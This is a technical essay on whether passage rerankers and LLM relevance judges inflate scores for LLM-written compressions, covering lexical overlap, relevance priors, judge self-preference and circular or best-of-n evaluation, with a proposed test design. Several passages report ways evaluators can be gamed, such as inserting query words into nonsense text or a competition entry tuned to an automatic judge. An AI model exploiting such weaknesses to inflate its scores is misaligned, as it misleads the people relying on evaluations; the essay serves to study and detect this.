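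Part of the gain may come from naming the subject. In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested six rerankers on Natural Questions, where all the candidates for a question came from the same Wikipedia page. When they put the page title in front of every candidate, four of the rerankers ranked the right passage first 8 to 13 percentage points more often. The other two, GPT-4o and its smaller version, were already above 80 per cent and barely changed. The title helped the rerankers recognise the right passage even though every candidate had the same one. A compressor that replaces "they" with "hedgehogs" could get some of the same benefit, and the higher score is justified if the reader would otherwise see the passage without its title.

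### Moving the answer to the front

The next change in the table adds no evidence, so a higher score is not a sign that the context contains more of what the reader model needs. The new order might still help the model, but only its answers could show that.

Fayyaz and colleagues moved the answer sentence through a document while keeping the other sentences in order. Every retriever they tested scored the document lower when the answer came later. MacAvaney and colleagues found a weaker effect in rerankers by shuffling the sentences of each passage. The shuffled versions did worse on average, at −0.13 for BERT and −0.16 for T5. Shuffling also makes a text less coherent, so these figures can't be attributed to the answer's position alone.

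### Repeating the question's words

Replacing "stay in it" with "hibernate" makes the answer clearer. Printing the question before the answer adds nothing, so any score increase from that repetition is undeserved.

When MacAvaney and colleagues replaced each passage with the query itself, the BERT reranker scored the query above the passage almost every time. The average was +0.98 overall and +0.96 against passages that human assessors had judged relevant. T5 preferred the query less strongly, at +0.67 overall and +0.27 against relevant passages. Of two passages with the same relevance grade, both rerankers also tended to favour the one that used the query's words more often, at about +0.4.

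Adding query-like text to a passage does not always raise its score. Appending four machine-generated queries that the passage might answer, rather than the test query itself, lowered the scores, to −0.22 for BERT and −0.47 for T5.

Hagström and colleagues looked for the effect in newer rerankers. For each question q, they took the best BM25 score among the right passages and subtracted the best among the wrong ones:

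D = max S(q, right passages) − max S(q, wrong passages)

A strongly negative D means that some wrong passage shares far more words with the question than any right one. The table shows how often bge-reranker-v2-gemma ranked a right passage first. This model belongs to the same family as the reranker in the two medical studies but is built on a different language model. LitQA2 has questions about biology papers, and DRUID has fact-checked claims with evidence from the web.

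| Dataset | Share of questions with D below −0.5 | Right passage first, D below −0.5 | Right passage first, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32% | 31% | 85% |
| LitQA2 | 31% | 47% | 92% |
| DRUID | 20% | 24% | 85% |

In the published DRUID figures for the low-D group, the six rerankers ranked the passage with the highest BM25 score first for 72 to 88 per cent of the claims, and a correct passage first for only 10 to 34 per cent. Random choice would probably have done better, since a typical DRUID claim has two correct passages among four.

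These results are correlations, and a right passage with few of the question's words may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as a missing subject. DRUID is also an unusually hard test because its creators used a Cohere reranker to collect the passages, so a similar model had already ranked the wrong ones highly. Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025), in *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, found only a weak correlation between word overlap and ranking quality in rerankers built on Llama 3.1, but still concluded that shared words can mislead such models.

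Fayyaz and colleagues isolated the effect of wording on dense retrievers more cleanly by changing only the form of a name. When the question used a short name, documents with the same short form scored higher than otherwise identical documents with a longer form. The reported t-statistics were 14.4 for Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, another retriever. Dividing these by the square root of 250, the number of pairs, gives average differences of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the matching form scored higher in about 82 per cent of pairs for Contriever and 85 per cent for Dragon+. A compressor that writes a name the way the question does would raise a passage's score in the same way.

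### LLM judges and the same weakness

Some evaluators replace the reranker with an LLM that labels each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine LLMs in this role in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They generated nonsense passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 labelled about 26 per cent of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o was much harder to fool with these passages. Real but irrelevant passages containing the query misled the models more often, although GPT-4 usually raised their labels only to 1.

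In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both adding a query's words without an answer and adding an answer without the query's words. They put one sentence at the start of irrelevant passages and had four small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, label the results. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence stated, without using those words, that orange cyprinids keep increasing in size. Another said only that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example, and a third repeated the query.

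Passages that gave the real answer in unfamiliar words mostly received a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. Passages that repeated the query often received a 3. Gemma gave most of these a 3, while Mistral and Qwen did so less often. The odd English of the answer sentences could have lowered their ratings, but a judge that assesses meaning should not rate a repeated question above them.

### Length and truncation

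The shortened hedgehog text drops the warning about mild years, and being shorter does not make it better evidence. It does give the reader fewer tokens to process, which is a real benefit, but a token count measures that better than a relevance score does.

Length alone also seems to have little effect on rerankers' scores, at least among short passages. MacAvaney and colleagues compared MS MARCO passages with the same relevance grade and found no significant length preference in BERT and a slight preference for longer passages in T5 (+0.06). Length seems to affect dense retrievers more, as Huang and colleagues' test with longer rewrites suggested.

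How a compressor shortens the text may matter more. When MacAvaney and colleagues removed common words and punctuation, T5's average fell to −0.83. BERT's was −0.26 on relevant passages, though it favoured the stripped version of irrelevant ones. Token pruning makes similar cuts, so a reranker could underrate pruned text that still works well for the reader.

Truncation can also give a condensed passage a higher score. A BERT cross-encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, including the question, and cuts off the rest. MS MARCO passages fit easily, but the five passages that Xu and colleagues gave their reader averaged 660 tokens in total. If an evaluator joined them into one text, such a reranker would cut off at least a fifth of it. A summary of all five could then outscore the joined text because the answer was in the truncated part. The summary deserves that advantage only if the reader has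 the same limit.

### Adding what the source does not say

The last hedgehog text contradicts its source, which says that many animals wake in mild years. It is also the most definite statement in the table, and a reranker is never given the source. Any increase in score that comes from an unsupported statement is undeserved.

Fayyaz and colleagues tested whether several of the effects above, combined, could outweigh a missing answer. One document repeated the name of the question's subject twice, then gave a sentence about the subject without the answer. The other contained the answer sentence, with four sentences from an unrelated article on either side. Eight retrieval models chose the document with the answer in 0.4 to 8.0 per cent of cases.

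They then gave the short document an extra sentence containing a plausible but false answer. The retrievers preferred this document to the one with the true answer every time, and GPT-4o and its smaller version answered less accurately with it than with no document. Given the document with the true answer, the two models were right 93.6 and 88.0 per cent of the time, so the unrelated sentences hardly affected their accuracy.

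The test is deliberately lopsided, since few real passages bury their answer in text from another article. It shows that the false statement didn't hurt the short document, but not that it raised the score, because the document was already winning almost every time without it.

### Documents that look relevant before anyone asks

The effects described so far depend mostly on how a text matches a question. A text may also score higher because it resembles documents that annotators tend to mark as relevant, whatever the question. Valentini and colleagues call this a relevance prior and write it P(R | d), the probability that document d carries a "relevant" label given only its content. The annotation process defines this prior, so a document can have a low prior and still be the best answer to somebody's question.

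Bayes' rule shows how the prior enters a score. For a model that predicts labels perfectly,

log [ P(R=1 | q, d) / P(R=0 | q, d) ] = log [ P(R=1 | d) / P(R=0 | d) ] + log [ P(q | d, R=1) / P(q | d, R=0) ]

The first term on the right is the prior, which does not depend on the query. If annotators mark 2 per cent of documents like one text as relevant and 4 per cent of documents like another, the second text starts with an advantage of about 0.71 on this scale for every query.

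To find out whether real retrievers learn such a prior, Valentini and colleagues took the document vectors of bge-en-icl, a dense retriever with public training data, and left the retriever itself unchanged. On these frozen vectors φ(d) they trained a simple classifier,

P(R | d) ≈ σ(w · φ(d) + b)

to separate documents labelled relevant from the negatives in the retriever's training data. The classifier never saw a query. They then tested it on new documents and measured how often a relevant one got a higher prior than a random unjudged one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The result was about 93 per cent on the fact-checking set FEVER, 76 per cent on Natural Questions and 62 per cent on MS MARCO. On SciFact it was no better than guessing.

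Some of this reflects topic rather than style. In Climate-FEVER, for example, the relevant documents are about climate, while the unjudged ones cover all of Wikipedia. The retriever's underlying language model also separated the two groups to some extent before any retrieval training, though less well than after it on eight of ten datasets.

### From a planted marker to real documents

A toy experiment shows that a learned prior can affect rankings. Valentini and colleagues made a training set of 1,000 questions with relevant documents, plus about 200,000 unjudged documents of similar topic and length. In the most biased version, they put the string "[X]" in front of every relevant document and none of the others. In a milder version, 90 per cent of relevant documents and 10 per cent of the others had it. In the control, half of the documents in each group had it.

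They trained two small retrievers on each version and tested them on new questions for which half of the relevant documents carried the marker. The retrievers trained on the biased version ranked relevant documents lower when the marker was missing, but the control retrievers and BM25 did not. The biased retrievers had learned to use a meaningless string as a sign of relevance because it correlated with the labels.

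For a test without a planted marker, the researchers paired each of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from the top tenth of the prior with the most similar paragraph from the bottom tenth. Because real documents differ in many ways at once, the matching used ten features, including length, perplexity, the density of names and numbers, and position in the article. An LLM wrote four queries for every paragraph. Three dense retrievers ranked the high-prior paragraphs substantially higher for their own queries than the low-prior ones for theirs, while BM25 showed a much smaller gap. Since the pairs had similar perplexity, predictability is unlikely to explain the difference.

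The queries are the weak point of this comparison. One pair matched a paragraph about the National Railway Museum in York with one about a historic building in a small Iowa town. A query for the Iowa paragraph asked how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters, which many other pages might answer better. If low-prior paragraphs led to vague queries like this more often, the queries would account for part of the gap. Valentini and colleagues call the evidence from real retrievers suggestive rather than causal.

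### Why summaries by people should gain too

To describe what annotators favour, Valentini and colleagues had an LLM compare 500 pairs of relevant and unjudged documents from each of four datasets. A second LLM then used the description to sort 250 new documents. It sorted 90 per cent correctly in Climate-FEVER and 81 per cent in FEVER, but only 67 per cent in the Wikipedia set MIRACL and 64 per cent in Natural Questions. The relevant documents tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. The unjudged ones were more often stubs on niche subjects or paragraphs from the middle of an article, with pronouns that referred to earlier text.

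Some of this follows from how people built the datasets. In MIRACL, annotators wrote their questions after reading the first 100 words of an article, so the answer was likely to be in the opening paragraph.

The hedgehog passage opens with "They", so it looks like a paragraph from the middle of an article. The merged version names its subject and stands on its own. If a reranker has learned the same preference as the retrievers, it could score the merged version higher for that reason alone, whether an LLM or a person merged the passages. The retrievers learned this preference from opening paragraphs written by people. A preference for summaries is therefore not the same as source bias, and it could appear in an evaluation that contains no LLM-written text.

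The prediction is less certain for very short summaries, because a one-sentence compression may look more like a stub than an overview. Stubs are among the documents that annotators passed over, and longer documents had higher priors in ten of eleven datasets. The exception was MS MARCO, where length and prior had almost no correlation.

All the models in this work were dense retrievers, and Valentini and colleagues leave open whether cross-encoders learn similar priors. As with the training account of source bias, the reasoning also applies to cross-encoders, but the measurements can't be assumed to hold for them.

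### Tests with actual summaries

MacAvaney and colleagues came closest to directly testing a reranker on condensed text. They took news articles with human-written summaries, used the headline as the query, and compared each model's scores for the summary and the full article. The BBC summaries are usually a single sentence, and the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries are about three bullet points. Positive values indicate a preference for the summary.

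| Source of articles | Pairs | BM25 | BERT reranker | T5 reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 17,959 | +0.66 | +0.49 | −0.03 |
| CNN | 7,254 | +0.37 | +0.16 | −0.64 |
| *Daily Mail* | 19,081 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.68 |

BERT often favoured human summaries over the full articles, which a bias towards LLM text cannot explain. Its results fall from row to row much as BM25's do, which suggests that words shared with the headline account for part of its preference. T5 usually favoured the full articles, which is evidence against a general rule that condensing a text raises its score.

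News articles are an imperfect stand-in for retrieved passages. They usually open with their main facts, so the answer is already near the front of the full text. Headlines are also not questions, and many articles exceed BERT's input limit.

Two studies used LLM-written summaries, but with LLM judges instead of rerankers. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise documents from three test collections in at most 80 or 120 tokens. On the collection with the longest documents (363 tokens on average), GPT-4o as judge labelled 21.1 per cent of the full documents irrelevant and 26.1 per cent of the 80-token summaries. The share with the top label also rose, from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent. Human assessors had labelled 37.3 per cent of the full documents irrelevant and given 8.6 per cent the top label. Both changes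 brought GPT-4o's shares closer to these, so they look more like better judgement than inflation.

On one collection, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B labelled as irrelevant 54 per cent of the full documents, 30 per cent of the 80-token summaries and 63 per cent of the 120-token summaries. An extra 40 tokens can hardly change the content that much, so the model's labels were probably unstable.

Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write summaries and longer versions of passages, and kept only those it judged to have preserved the meaning. All four of their judges tended to give the summaries lower labels than the originals. The longer versions raised low labels and sometimes reduced high ones, but random relabelling would do that too, because labels can't go below 0 or above 3.

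Summaries did not reliably get higher labels in either study. K-COMP's compressions may have done so well because its compressor saw the query, which the summarisers did not, but the evaluators and texts also differed. None of the studies described here ran a direct test, in which one reranker would score compressions by an LLM that has seen the question, verbatim extracts, and human-written summaries of the same passages.

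## Evaluators that share a model or training signal with what they judge

Most of the rerankers described so far had no part in producing the texts they scored. An evaluator lacks this independence when the same LLM writes and grades the compressions, or when the compressor was trained using the reranker that later scores its output. In either case, a high score may show only that the compressor and the evaluator agree.

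### LLM rankings graded by LLM judges

Balog and colleagues, whose rewriting tests found no preference for LLM-written passages, also tested whether LLM judges favour rankings made by LLMs. Each ranker reordered the top 100 BM25 results for the DL19 and DL20 queries. One ranker, Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared passages two at a time and ordered them by how often each won. The researchers also built a "perfect" ranking by sorting the same results by the human assessors' grades, and then damaged it in controlled ways. They calculated NDCG@10 for every ranking using the human grades, and again using the grades from each of four Gemini models. The table shows the results for one judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

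| Ranking | DL19, human grades | DL19, Gemini judge | DL20, human grades | DL20, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ordering | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| Perfect ordering with top two and bottom two swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |

On DL19, the perfect ordering beat the Gemini ranker by 0.145 under the human grades but lost to it by 0.083 under the Gemini judge's grades. A preference for LLM-generated text can't explain the reversal, because the rankings contained no such text, only the original MS MARCO passages in different orders. The ranker's score of 0.947 under the Gemini judge means its top ten was close to the best order possible under that judge's grades.

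An ordering that perfectly follows the assessors' grades can still lose to a Gemini ranker when the judge is also a Gemini model. Suppose the assessors grade passage A 3 and passage B 2, while both Gemini models do the opposite. The perfect ordering puts A first. If a passage earns points equal to its grade in first place and 0.63 of those points in second, the judge gives this ordering 2 + 3 × 0.63 = 3.89 points out of a possible 4.26, or 0.91. The Gemini ranker puts B first and gets 1. Such disagreements must have been common, because the judge and the assessors agreed only moderately on which passages were relevant. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.46 on DL19 and 0.36 on DL20.

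Balog and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are biased towards LLM rankers, but the table supports a narrower claim. BM25 is not an LLM, yet its score on DL19 rose by 0.206 when the Gemini judge replaced the human grades, slightly more than the Gemini ranker's 0.200. The judge was lenient, which raises the score of almost any ranking, although the Gemini ranker had less room to improve before reaching 1. The perfect ordering also had an advantage under the human grades because the researchers built it from them. The reversal therefore shows that the judge and the human assessors disagreed about relevance, but not which of them was right.

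Comparing two LLM rankers avoids this problem, because neither used the human grades. On DL20, a ranker built on Google's FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash under the human grades (0.718 and 0.699), but the difference was not significant. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored significantly higher (0.933 and 0.917). When Gemini 1.5 Flash was both judge and ranker, its lead over the next-best LLM ranker grew from 0.016 to 0.028 on DL20, and from 0.019 to 0.039 on DL19. With so few queries, this is only a hint that sharing a model matters. RankT5 also beat the perfect ordering under the Gemini judge, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the ranker and judge being related.

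Anyone who knows which judge will be used can exploit this. Balog and colleagues cite a case from Clarke and Dietz in which a retrieval competition entry built to do so ranked 5th under automatic grading but 28th under human grading.

### Asking about quality or about the question

An LLM's preference for model-written text can depend on the prompt. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 70B rewrite 1,000 passages from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MS MARCO. The same two models then rated the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 5. With one prompt, they saw only the passage and rated how good it was, considering "writing style and factuality". With the other, they also saw the question and rated how suitable the passage was for answering it.

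The table gives the average rating of the rewrites minus that of the originals, for passages with the correct answer. An asterisk marks p below 0.05.

| Rater | Dataset | Rewriter | Quality prompt | Suitability prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | +0.13* | +0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | Llama 2 | +0.19* | +0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | GPT-3.5 | +0.13* | +0.02 |
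| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | Llama 2 | +0.20* | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | +0.21* | +0.44* |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | Llama 2 | +0.24* | +0.56* |
| Llama 2 | MS MARCO | GPT-3.5 | +0.32* | +0.16* |
| Llama 2 | MS MARCO | Llama 2 | +0.37* | +0.23* |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both rated the rewrites higher when asked about quality. When asked about suitability, GPT-3.5 had no significant preference. Llama 2's preference shrank on MS MARCO but more than doubled on Natural Questions.

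Part of that increase arose because Llama 2's ratings on Natural Questions were about twice as spread out with the suitability prompt. Measured in standard deviations, its preference there stayed at about 0.5 when the prompt changed, while on MS MARCO it fell from about 0.6 to 0.2. The original passages in Natural Questions were all 100 words long, which suggests that a program had cut them out of longer articles. If some began or ended mid-sentence, part of the rewrites' advantage may have come from repairing the breaks.

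The results with the quality prompt are also weak evidence of bias, since that prompt included an instruction to consider style. They don't show strict self-preference either, at least for GPT-3.5, which rated Llama 2's rewrites above its own on both datasets.

A further test by Chen and colleagues is more worrying for evaluating compressed text. They replaced the correct answers in the rewrites with plausible false ones and compared these texts with the true originals. When asked about suitability, GPT-3.5 rated the true human passages above its own false ones, by 0.27 on Natural Questions and 0.40 on MS MARCO. Llama 2 rated its own false passages 0.41 above the true human ones on Natural Questions and level with them on MS MARCO.

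The two models also answered questions from pairs of passages and reported which passage they had used. When both passages contained the correct answer, neither model consistently favoured its own rewrites. An LLM wrote other passages from the question and its answer, without paraphrasing a source. In a sample of 100, GPT-3.5 chose these 86 per cent of the time on Natural Questions and 75 per cent on MS MARCO, compared with 38 and 57 per cent for Llama 2. These passages resemble the output of PMC-LLaMA and K-COMP's compressor more than plain rewrites do, because those models also wrote for a particular question.

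An ordinary cross-encoder takes no instructions, so an evaluator can't tell it to ignore style.

### Choosing between human and LLM descriptions

LLMs show a larger preference for LLM-generated text when they choose between two descriptions of the same thing. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave five models pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by an LLM, about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The prompts asked about the item rather than the writing. For products, the 2024 preprint gives the wording as "what do you recommend choosing?" Human raters did the same task with texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

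| Item | LLM text by | Humans chose the LLM's item | LLMs chose the LLM's item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between people and LLMs is large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part preliminary. The two texts also matched less closely in content than those in the rewriting experiments. The models wrote the film summaries from just a title and year, and the product descriptions from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human text.

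In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) points out that the prompts didn't say who had written each text, so the models may have responded to something other than AI authorship itself. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three LLMs who had written their source documents and found that the models could show the opposite bias, favouring sources labelled as human when citing evidence for an answer.

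The five models that chose between the texts had also written them, so the data can show whether each one favoured its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the choices with the model

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ · [i = j] + remainder

where yᵢⱼ is how often model j chose the text by model i over the human text. The term aᵢ is how much the writer's text appeals to every model, and bⱼ is how much the chooser favours LLM text in general. Only γ measures strict self-preference, because it applies only when writer and chooser are the same model.

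Żatuchin estimated γ at 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The overall figure was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By Żatuchin's estimate, the pooled test would have detected a real effect of five points 97 per cent of the time, so a large one is unlikely in these data. By contrast, every one of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77 per cent of the time. The models mostly shared a preference for the same LLM texts. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.)

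The same method gave a different result, a γ of 14.8 points, for an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues in which four LLMs answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by an LLM. However, models favoured text from their own family almost as much as their own. Żatuchin notes that a passage a model writes for itself repeats what the model would already say about the answer, so the model may favour the passage for its content rather than its writing. A faithful compression should mostly avoid this problem because its content comes from the source passages.

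### Separating self-preference from quality

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Looking only at cases where its answer is worse does not fully isolate self-preference, since a model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how strongly a judge favours its own inferior answer over a better one, repeats the comparison with another model's inferior answer, and counts only the difference as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference found without this control remained.

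The difference that remained after the control varied between models. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.5 per cent, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0 per cent, and 19.3 points of that remained after the control.

News summaries are the closest case to compression in this study. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average vote of 49.2 per cent, 17.8 points less than it gave inferior summaries by other models. This is the reverse of self-preference, though the result rests on 59 examples and on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

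*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also traces much of the apparent self-preference to quality. Ten models scored their own and other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by the widest margin, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, no positive self-preference remained.

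Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found more variation. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers to everyday requests that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. For each model, they calculated how often it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written both. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. The differences ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

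This baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It averages over answers by many other models, so it can't correct for a style that all judges like. A model with such a style would get a positive score even if it gave its own text no special treatment. A score near zero also doesn't always show that a judge is impartial. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

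In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that judges favoured models of their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though they never scored their own output. Using a different model from the same developer is therefore not enough to make a judge independent.

Developers have since replaced the main models used in the ranking, rating and description experiments: Gemini 1.5, GPT-3.5, Llama 2, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.6, were not tested on judging passages for relevance, and those two already have successors as well. None of the studies described here repeats the ranking or passage-rating experiment with a current model. Yang and colleagues' results varied widely, so it is risky to assume that a new judge will behave like an old one.

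### Compressors that learn from a reranker

Evaluation can be circular even without an LLM judge. A reranker can shape a compressor by filtering its training examples, providing the score it is trained to increase, or selecting which text to keep. If the same reranker then grades the output, the result partly measures how closely the compressor matches that reranker's scoring.

The most direct case is DSLR, which *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) describes as an extractive method that uses existing rerankers. The reranker scores each sentence against the query, and DSLR keeps those above a threshold in their original order. If the four sentences of a passage score 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, dropping the last two raises the average sentence score from 0.45 to 0.75. The average would rise by the same amount even if the reranker were wrong about every sentence.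 Scoring the joined text with the same reranker would not simply give this average, but the reranker would still be scoring sentences it had chosen.

Provence, the compressor that Chirkova and colleagues built, has a less direct link. In its combined version, they started from a trained reranker and taught it to mark which parts of a passage to keep while still scoring the whole passage. Training in effect minimises

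L = − Σ log P(yₖ) + λ (s − z)²

where yₖ says whether token k belongs in the shortened text, s is the original reranker's score for the passage, z is Provence's own score, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term teaches compression, and the second keeps the new model's scores close to the old one's.

Llama 3 8B produced the labels for the first term by answering training questions from the retrieved passages and citing the sentences it used, so the reranker's scores did not directly decide which sentences to keep. But the model being trained started from a reranker's weights, and a DeBERTa reranker helped select the training passages from MS MARCO.

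Chirkova and colleagues evaluated Provence by how well reader models answered questions from the shortened passages, and found little or no loss across several subject areas. Unlike that test, grading the same output with the original reranker would be at least partly circular. Another reranker trained on MS MARCO would be a better check but not a fully independent one. The issue is likely to come up again, since *UniCoRn* is a benchmark for models that, like Provence, both rerank and compress passages.

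Other compressors learn from the reader's answers. In *Less Is More* (2025), a fixed LLM reader answers each question from the compressor's summary, and the compressor earns a reward for how closely that answer matches the correct one. Developers would test the compressor on the same measure it was trained on, but that measure is the one they care about. The reward doesn't check faithfulness, because a summary earns the same reward whether its right answer came from the passages or from the compressor's own memory.

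### Picking the best of several compressions

A reranker can also inflate a result without any training, if developers generate several compressions and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that a compressor writes n equally good summaries of the same passages, and that a reranker's scores for them vary at random around 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a bell-curve distribution. The expected score of the winner is

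0.70 + 0.10 · m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten.

Now suppose a second reranker, with the same average and spread, grades the winner. If its random errors correlate at ρ with the first reranker's, the winner's expected score is 0.70 + 0.10 · ρ · m(n). The last column of the table shows how often the winner would beat a source passage whose score under the first reranker comes from the same distribution.

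| Summaries written | Score from the same reranker | Second reranker, ρ = 0.8 | Second reranker, ρ = 0.3 | Winner beats an equal source passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 95% |

With ten summaries, the reported score rises from 0.70 to 0.85 even though none of them is better than the others. A second reranker helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. If it learned from similar data and shares most of those errors, as in the 0.8 column, most of the inflation remains.

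In practice, some of the variation in scores will reflect real differences between summaries. If those differences account for 40 per cent of the variance, about 40 per cent of the gain from selection is real. Of the 0.15 gained by picking the best of ten, about 0.06 would be real improvement and the other 0.09 would be luck.

Training a compressor to raise a reranker's score has a similar but lasting effect. The compressor can learn whatever wording the reranker overrates and use it in every summary. Scoring a single fresh summary per question would remove the inflation shown in the table, but the compressor would still use any wording it had learned this way.

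## How to test an evaluation for this bias

An evaluator who has only the scores of a compression and its source can't tell how much of the difference comes from the reranker's preference for LLM-generated text. To find out, the evaluator can have the reranker score other versions of the same passage that each share some of the compression's features but not others. None of the studies described so far ran a full set of these tests on a compressor, but they supply most of the designs. Most of the tests need only a few hundred questions, the compressor and the reranker.

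### A fair pool

For each question, the pool should start with one source text and one compression. A random ranking would put the compression first 50% of the time, and the evaluator should report that figure next to the result. If the compressor read five passages, the source text should be all five joined together, because the reader model would get all five without compression. The joined text has to fit within the reranker's input limit. The compression should be the first one the compressor writes, since picking the best of several inflates the score by luck. The reranker should not have been used to train the compressor.

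Length is harder to match. A compression can't be as long as its source, but every other text in the test can match the length of one or the other. Prompts control length poorly. For the longer paraphrases in their length test, Huang and colleagues suggested adding about 10 per cent, but the paraphrases in one collection averaged 45 per cent longer. An evaluator therefore has to count the tokens in each text and regenerate any that miss the target length.

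A fair pool makes the win rate interpretable, but a high win rate is not enough to show bias. A compression that wins 80 per cent of the time may be better than its source.

### Four versions of each passage

The main part of the test compares four texts that differ in content and wording. The scores below are invented averages on a reranker's raw scale.

| | Original wording | LLM wording |
|---|---|---|
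| Whole passage | Source passage: 1.2 | Rewrite control: 1.5 |
| Selected content | Verbatim extract: 2.0 | LLM compression: 2.6 |

The model used for compression also writes the rewrite control, paraphrasing the whole passage without seeing the question. To make the extract, a person or a separate program copies the source sentences that the compression draws on, keeping them in order. The reranker under test must not select these sentences, because the extract would then contain whatever that reranker scores highly.

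Rewriting adds 0.3 to the score, and extraction adds 0.8. If the two effects simply added up, the compression would score 2.3. It scores 2.6, which leaves a remainder:

remainder = compression − extract − rewrite + source = 2.6 − 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.2 = 0.3

The 0.3 from rewriting is the best estimate of source bias, because rewriting is meant to change the writer but not the content. It may still include some real gain in clarity or an accidental change of meaning, so someone should read a sample of the pairs. The 0.8 from extraction can't be a preference for LLM text, since people wrote every word of the extract. That increase can still be undeserved, for instance if the extract leaves out a qualification. With some rerankers, extraction may even lower the score, since two cross-encoders scored passages higher after someone added an irrelevant sentence.

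The remainder may have causes other than bias, because a compressor does things that neither rewriting nor extraction does. It may combine a date from one passage with a name from another, as in the merged hedgehog text, and so deserve a higher score. It may repeat the question. It may also state an answer that the passages don't support, which raises the reranker's score but is a fault in the compressor rather than a preference for LLM wording.

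A faithfulness check helps separate these cases. Suppose 70 per cent of the compressions contain only supported claims. If the remainder is 0.05 for those and 0.88 for the others, the average is still 0.3, but nearly all of it comes from compressions with unsupported claims. If the remainder is 0.3 in both groups, invention does not explain it, and merging, echoing or a stronger effect of wording on short texts becomes more likely.

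A fifth text, the LLM's paraphrase of the extract, can test that last possibility. The LLM again writes it without seeing the question. If the paraphrase scores 2.3, LLM wording adds 0.3 in both short and long texts, and the rest of the compression's lead comes from something else the compressor did. If it scores 2.6, LLM wording adds twice as much in short texts as in long ones, and the whole gap between the extract and the compression looks like source bias.

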